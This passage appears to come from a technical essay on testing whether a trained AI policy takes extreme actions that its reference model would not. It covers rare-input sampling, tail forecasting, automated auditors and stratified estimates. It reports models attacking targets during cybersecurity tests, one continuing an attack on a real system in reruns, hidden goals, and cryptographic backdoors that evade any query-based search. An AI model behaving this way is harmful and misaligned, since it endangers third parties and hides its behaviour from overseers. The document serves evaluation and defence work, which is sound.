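None of these tests measured divergence from a reference, so what their results imply depends heavily on how a reference would have behaved. The 60% rate for Mythos 5 would be no evidence of divergence if a reference attacked just as often on the same challenges. If the reference attacked 1% of the time, the data processing inequality would give a minimum average divergence of 2.1 nats per run. If it attacked once in a million runs, the minimum would be 7.6 nats, and only this last case would point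 to extreme selection.

The reference model also has to be able to do the task. A model trained only to predict text might never manage a long sequence of tool calls, in which case the divergence from it would largely reflect new skills. An earlier version from the same training run that can already use the tools would be a better choice.

Anthropic made a limited comparison of this kind. It looked for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning did not produce the tendency, though it concerns the model's reasoning and not how often the model took harmful actions.

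An analyst would also need a percentile profile, because severe misbehaviour does not necessarily score highly. The most serious attempts in the institute's tests failed and earned no points, so ranking whole runs by final score would place them no higher than any other failure. To find out whether the model was choosing the actions most likely to win, the analyst could instead rank its next action, just before the attack, by how likely that action was to lead to solving the challenge.

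Rates for individual tasks are just as important, because an overall rate of 60% does not show whether the attacks happen on the same challenges every time. Finding out takes several runs per task, because a single run can mislead. In one incident Anthropic studied, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realized the target was real, but it kept going in most reruns from points in that transcript.

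Testers could separate opportunity from disposition by running both the trained policy and the reference on four versions of each task, with and without an available shortcut and with and without an honest solution. If the trained policy takes the shortcut more often than the reference only when no honest solution exists, the difficulty of the goal contributes to the misbehaviour. If it also does so when an honest solution is easy, the misbehaviour is less likely to be a last resort.

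The institute's runs were all cybersecurity challenges, so they don't show how far Mythos 5 had moved from its reference on everyday requests. To find out, an analyst would also have to measure divergence and percentiles on ordinary tasks drawn from real use, rather than tasks chosen because they offer opportunities for extreme behaviour.

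## Which inputs would have to be sampled

A tester can measure divergence and percentiles only on the inputs in the test set. A policy that takes extreme actions on rare inputs looks ordinary until the set includes one of them. Random sampling will eventually include one, but that may take far more inputs than a normal evaluation uses.

### Random sampling

Let $e$ again be the share of inputs on which a policy departs from its reference. The chance that $n$ independent random inputs include none of these is $(1-e)^n$, or roughly $\exp(-ne)$ when $e$ is small. This chance falls to 5% at $n=(\ln 20)/e\approx 3/e$. To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected input, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 random inputs if one in a thousand is affected, and about 3 million if one in a million is.

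The top-millionth policy departs from its reference on 0.1% of inputs. A test set of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of these inputs, in which case the measured average divergence is zero. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one, which happens to give the right average, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives at least twice the true average. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{ne}$ times the true average, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $e$ is the fraction of inputs affected. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is therefore as large as the average itself, and reducing it to 10% of the average would take about 100,000 prompts.

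The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can show. If none of $n$ random inputs produces an extreme action, the tester can be 95% confident that the share of inputs that would is below $3/n$. For 10,000 inputs the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 extreme actions a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

These figures assume that one reply is enough to reveal the behaviour. If affected inputs produce it only one time in ten, the tester needs ten times as many inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single reply can miss by putting 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer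 to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To find at least one example of the behaviour, a tester with a fixed number of replies should still spread them over new random inputs. By Jensen's inequality, $k$ replies to $k$ different random inputs are at least as likely to include the behaviour as $k$ replies to a single random input. Sampling the same input repeatedly is useful later, to find out whether it produces the behaviour every time or only occasionally.

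### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Developers cannot run millions of test inputs for every behaviour they worry about. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst input in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They start from each input's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled reply to it shows a specified behaviour. This probability is informative even when no sampled reply shows the behaviour, because one in a thousand is a stronger warning than one in a billion.

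The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ test inputs.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share $S$ of test inputs that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln S=a\psi+b$.
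4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ to forecast the worst of $n$ inputs. The forecast score is $-(\ln n+b)/a$, which converts back to a probability. (The paper prints the sign of $b$ reversed.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample approximately follow a Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

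Suppose the top 1% of 1,000 test inputs have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$, and the single worst has $10^{-4}$. Moving from one input in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies $-\ln p$ by two-thirds. If the trend follows a straight line, every further factor of ten multiplies it by two-thirds again, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 inputs, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

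Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. In the main experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, because a model's probability for a fixed sentence can be computed in a single pass. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the results with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

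The method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit did so in 72%, which matters to a developer because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

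The method's advantage was larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed an elicitation probability that almost no test queries had reached. Its errors averaged about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. The method also worked on less adversarial inputs. In one experiment, they gave a model 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, along with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, the method's forecasts of how many later prompts would do so were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal fit.

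All of this assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the worst unseen query, but they randomly split a dataset of 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so almost every question had rewordings in both halves. This makes the forecast easier than it would be for new questions. Schwarzer and Niekum's similar forecasts of offensive replies were consistently too low.

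Such a fit can underestimate the risk from a trigger that the test set does not contain. In the example above, suppose one query in 100,000 contains a trigger that produces the behaviour every time. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 test queries contains the trigger, in which case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then 1.7%, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them contains the trigger, which would make the true figure 100%. The slope of the line reflects how the behaviour's probability varies among ordinary queries, which may be unrelated to the trigger.

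The fit could give a warning if inputs that resemble the trigger also make the behaviour more likely. Such inputs do have this effect with some planted backdoors, but they had very little effect with those that Goel and colleagues trained on near misses.

Extreme choice in general is even harder to forecast than a named behaviour. If the behaviour is "a reply in the reference's top thousandth", the reference has an elicitation probability of 0.001 on every input. A policy that differs from the reference only on a few rare inputs also has a probability of 0.001 on all the others, so if the test inputs include none of the rare ones, there is no trend to extrapolate.

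### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A tester who can specify exactly how inputs are generated can use better methods than random sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a particular unlikely token is a small model's top next token on random strings of a known kind, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code.

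One approach is *importance sampling*. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution that favours the ones likely to produce the behaviour, then corrects for having done so. If $w(x)$ is the true frequency of input $x$, $v(x)$ is its frequency in the new distribution, and $B(x)$ is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim w}[B(x)=1]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim v}\left[\frac{w(x)}{v(x)}\,B(x)\right].$$

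Suppose a behaviour occurs on one input in a million, and the new distribution makes every input that produces it 10,000 times as common. About 100 of 10,000 draws will show the behaviour. Each is given a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is $100/10{,}000/10{,}000=10^{-6}$, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain random sampling would need 100 million draws for the same precision.

The difficulty is finding a good new distribution. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses the model's gradients to favour tokens that raise the target token's score. Another moves from input to input by replacing one token at a time. If a method finds no input that produces the target token, its estimate is zero.

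The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on random inputs instead of searching for such inputs. The tester records the activations from which the model computes the next token. The best version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

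Wu and Hilton tried these methods on models with one, two and four layers, using tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling.

They also describe a case where the order would reverse. In it, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. No practical search could find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives an excellent estimate of how often that hash appears.

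Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same small models and range of probabilities, and found that the input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their alternative, *multilevel splitting*, breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards those scoring below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion.

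This method came closest to the true values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token than those of activation extrapolation. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, so Parulekar and Liu conclude that a tester who mainly fears missing a catastrophe may prefer it. They also warn that an activation reached by splitting may not correspond to any real text. Even the true values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

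None of this yet applies to an agent that handles real requests. The models had at most four layers, the behaviour was a single token, and each token of the input was random and independent of the others. Angell and colleagues get closer by applying importance sampling to whole replies. They make harmful replies more common by adding a vector to a model's activations, sample from the altered model, and reweight each reply by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates match those from plain sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. But they estimate the risk for one question at a time, so the tester still has to decide which questions to ask.

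### Choosing inputs on purpose

A tester can improve the odds of finding extreme behaviour by focusing on inputs where they guess it is likely or would do the most damage, but they then give less attention to other inputs.

Inputs on which the reference's replies vary widely in score are a natural place to start, since training with a KL penalty gains most by diverging there. Ten reference replies per input are enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.1 points from one of 3. But selecting inputs by their spread in score misses tasks on which the reference almost never produces the high-scoring reply. On the coding task it passes once in a million attempts, for example, all ten replies will fail and the spread will be zero. This criterion also misses any trigger unrelated to the score.

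High-stakes inputs deserve extra attention even if extreme actions are no more likely there. For an agent, the log of requests usually shows whether it could delete files, spend money or publish something, so the tester can pick out the high-stakes requests without running either model. The log can be wrong, as were the prompts in the Anthropic incidents that described a connected model as offline. Selecting requests by the agent's permissions also misses harm done through words alone, such as bad medical advice.

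Cohen and colleagues' argument about new situations is a reason to sample inputs on which the reference is uncertain. A tester can look for high entropy in the reference's predictions, or for disagreement among several reference models. Many such inputs are harmless, such as a request for a poem, which has a huge number of plausible replies. A more serious problem is that a model can be confidently wrong in a situation unlike any in its training data, and such an input would not stand out.

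Past misbehaviour can also help testers choose which inputs to sample. In the test records, extreme choices clustered on long, hard tasks. Testers can vary such features systematically. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, varies 12 features of a model's environment and estimates how much each one changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. A tester could use the features with the largest effects to sort real requests into groups. This works only for kinds of misbehaviour that testers have already thought to test.

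The exact wording of a prompt also matters, whichever criterion the tester uses. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harmful replies. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for one rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies much sooner. Testing one wording is therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond when users ask the same thing in other ways.

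### Automated search

A tester can have another model search for inputs instead of choosing them by hand. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train an "investigator" model to write prompts that make a target model behave in a specified way. They first train it on ordinary prompts and the target's replies to predict the prompt from the reply. They then reward it for prompts that make the desired reply more probable. On a set of harmful requests, the investigator succeeded every time against Llama-3.1 8B.

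In some training runs, the investigator settled on one strategy, asking the target to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues then penalized prompts similar to those from earlier rounds, which led the investigator to other strategies, such as opening with a list of topics. A search can therefore succeed every time while exploring only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Rare behaviours are also hard to search for, because a search that never produces the behaviour gets no feedback to improve on. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from the research lab Transluce describes a workaround in which a separate model proposes replies that show the behaviour, and the investigator gets partial credit for prompts that make such replies more plausible.

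*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds similar guidance to Bloom, an automated auditing tool. In Bloom, one model invents scenarios in which a behaviour might appear, plays the user in a conversation with the target, and rates the target's behaviour from 0 to 10. *BLOOM-WILT* lets this auditing model revise its approach after seeing earlier ratings. It also samples replies from a mixture of the target's ordinary next-token probabilities and those it has when told to show the behaviour.

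The average rating for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B rose from 5.1 to 10, where 5.1 was the average for the best of eight ordinary attempts. Across four small models and eight behaviours, the method beat the original tool in 30 of 32 combinations. The original tool could reach the same ratings, but only with many more samples.

The replies that Skapars and Manino found used tokens about as probable as those in ordinary replies. That makes them plausible examples, but it doesn't show how often the unmodified model would produce them, since a reply made of ordinary tokens can still be very unlikely. Skapars and Manino argue that examples are more useful to developers than rates, because a developer can study an example and train against it, but deciding whether a policy is mild requires both examples and rates.

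These searches start from a description of the behaviour, and a tester who suspects concentrated maximization may not have one. Investigator agents do much worse without one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with interpretability tools discovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

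*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits can also depend on the background material it receives. An audit can also fail because the test model doesn't reliably show its planted behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with planted behaviours for auditors to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these models, and only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Failing to find the behaviour in one of the other six is weak evidence against an auditor.

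A tester without a description could use optimization to search for prompts on which the trained policy's reply outranks a large number of reference replies. This would target extreme choices directly, whatever form they take. The search could still fail in the two ways Jones and colleagues identify for optimization in general. It might find inputs so unusual that no user would ever send them, or miss extreme choices on inputs that users do send.

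### Turning a chosen sample into a rate

Oversampling risky inputs makes extreme behaviour look more common than it is. To correct for this, the tester divides real inputs into groups that don't overlap, known as strata, and samples at random within each one. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of real inputs, and $k_h$ of the $n_h$ inputs sampled from it show the behaviour, the estimated overall rate is

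$$\hat e=\sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

Stratified sampling is importance sampling with the same correction for every input in a stratum. Suppose 1% of requests give an agent high-risk permissions, and the tester samples 1,000 of these and 1,000 others. If 20 of the first group and none of the second show extreme actions, the raw rate is 1%. Weighting each group by its share of requests gives a corrected estimate of $0.01\times 2\% + 0.99\times 0\% = 0.02\%$.

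Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary requests. Even if a sample of 1,000 of them contains no extreme choices, the true rate among ordinary requests could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 15 times the estimate for all requests. Sampling only risky requests would therefore leave the overall rate almost unknown.

Inputs from an automated search and scenarios that a model invents don't fit into this formula, because nobody knows how often real users send anything like them. Anthropic defines Bloom's "elicitation rate" as the share of generated conversations that receive a rating of at least 7 out of 10. This rate is useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

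### Backdoors that no search can find

Some backdoors stay hidden under any practical choice of test inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this with digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check with a public key. The altered model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

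Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible. A tester who can only query the model will therefore measure zero divergence on every input they try, however they choose the inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under a further cryptographic assumption, that even reading all the weights would not help for certain simple models built on random features.

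The proofs concern a deliberate attacker with a secret key, but ordinary training has no such key. If a policy learns to maximize only on high-stakes tasks, it must recognize them by features of real requests, and a tester can put the same features into a test prompt. Guessing the right features may be hard, but no theorem shows that it is infeasible.

A signature backdoor also has almost no effect on ordinary traffic, since users are very unlikely to produce a valid signature by accident. A random sample of real requests would correctly show a negligible rate of triggering until the attacker uses the key. A monitor that runs a clean reference model on the same input could then detect that the two models disagree.

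Nor do the proofs imply that most hidden behaviours are undetectable, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparisons showed.

### A plan for one million replies

Suppose a developer has a log of 10 million real requests and can generate one million replies in total from the trained policy and its reference. Ranking one policy reply per request against 1,000 reference replies would use up the million replies after about 1,000 requests.

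Ranking in stages is far cheaper. The developer compares the policy's reply with 10 reference replies first, and continues only if it beats them all. The next stage adds 90 more reference replies, and the last adds 900. A reply that would rank first against all 1,000 always survives, while an ordinary reply passes the first stage with a chance of 1 in 11 and the second with an overall chance of 1 in 101. The average cost for a request on which the policy matches its reference is

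$$1+10+\frac{90}{11}+\frac{900}{101}\approx 28\ \text{replies},$$

so 30,000 requests take about 843,000 replies. The developer divides them among three strata:

| Requests | Share of traffic | Requests sampled | Affected share of all traffic that the sample would catch with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can delete, pay or publish | 1% | 10,000 | 0.0003% |
| Other requests with widely varying scores | 1% | 5,000 | 0.0006% |
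| All the rest | 98% | 15,000 | 0.02% |

The developer uses the log to identify requests in the first stratum. To find those in the second, the developer scores 20,000 reference replies, 10 for each of 2,000 requests, and trains a small classifier to predict the spread of scores from a request's text. Automated search uses another 30,000 replies, and about 107,000 remain in reserve for follow-up.

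Suppose the policy takes top-millionth actions on one request in 10,000, and half of these affected requests are in the high-permission stratum. The sample will include about 50 affected requests from that stratum, whereas 30,000 requests drawn at random from all traffic would include about three affected requests in total. Each affected request goes through every stage, so these 50 will use about 49,000 replies from the reserve.

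The policy's replies to about 30 other requests will also rank first, but only by luck. The developer can separate these requests from the real cases by sampling five more replies from the policy for each of the 80, or 400 in all. The developer can then generate 10,000 more reference replies for each of five confirmed requests. If the policy's replies still rank first, the policy is selecting from roughly the top ten-thousandth or higher.

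Affected requests are harder to catch among ordinary requests. The sample of 15,000 ordinary requests will include fewer than one affected request on average, and 46% of the time it will include none. In that case, the developer would report a rate of 0.005% from high-permission requests and note that ordinary requests could add up to 0.02%. The true total, 0.01%, lies within that range.

If the guess about permissions is wrong and all the affected requests are ordinary ones, the plan would have a 78% chance of catching at least one, compared with 95% for 30,000 requests drawn at random from all traffic. A developer who is less confident in the criteria should move more of the sample to the ordinary stratum.

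The search should come last, because it can start from the confirmed requests. The developer changes one feature at a time, such as the permissions, the wording or the availability of a shortcut, until the extreme replies stop. Once the developer knows which feature is responsible, they can count the logged requests that contain it without generating more replies, which may reveal affected requests that the sample missed.
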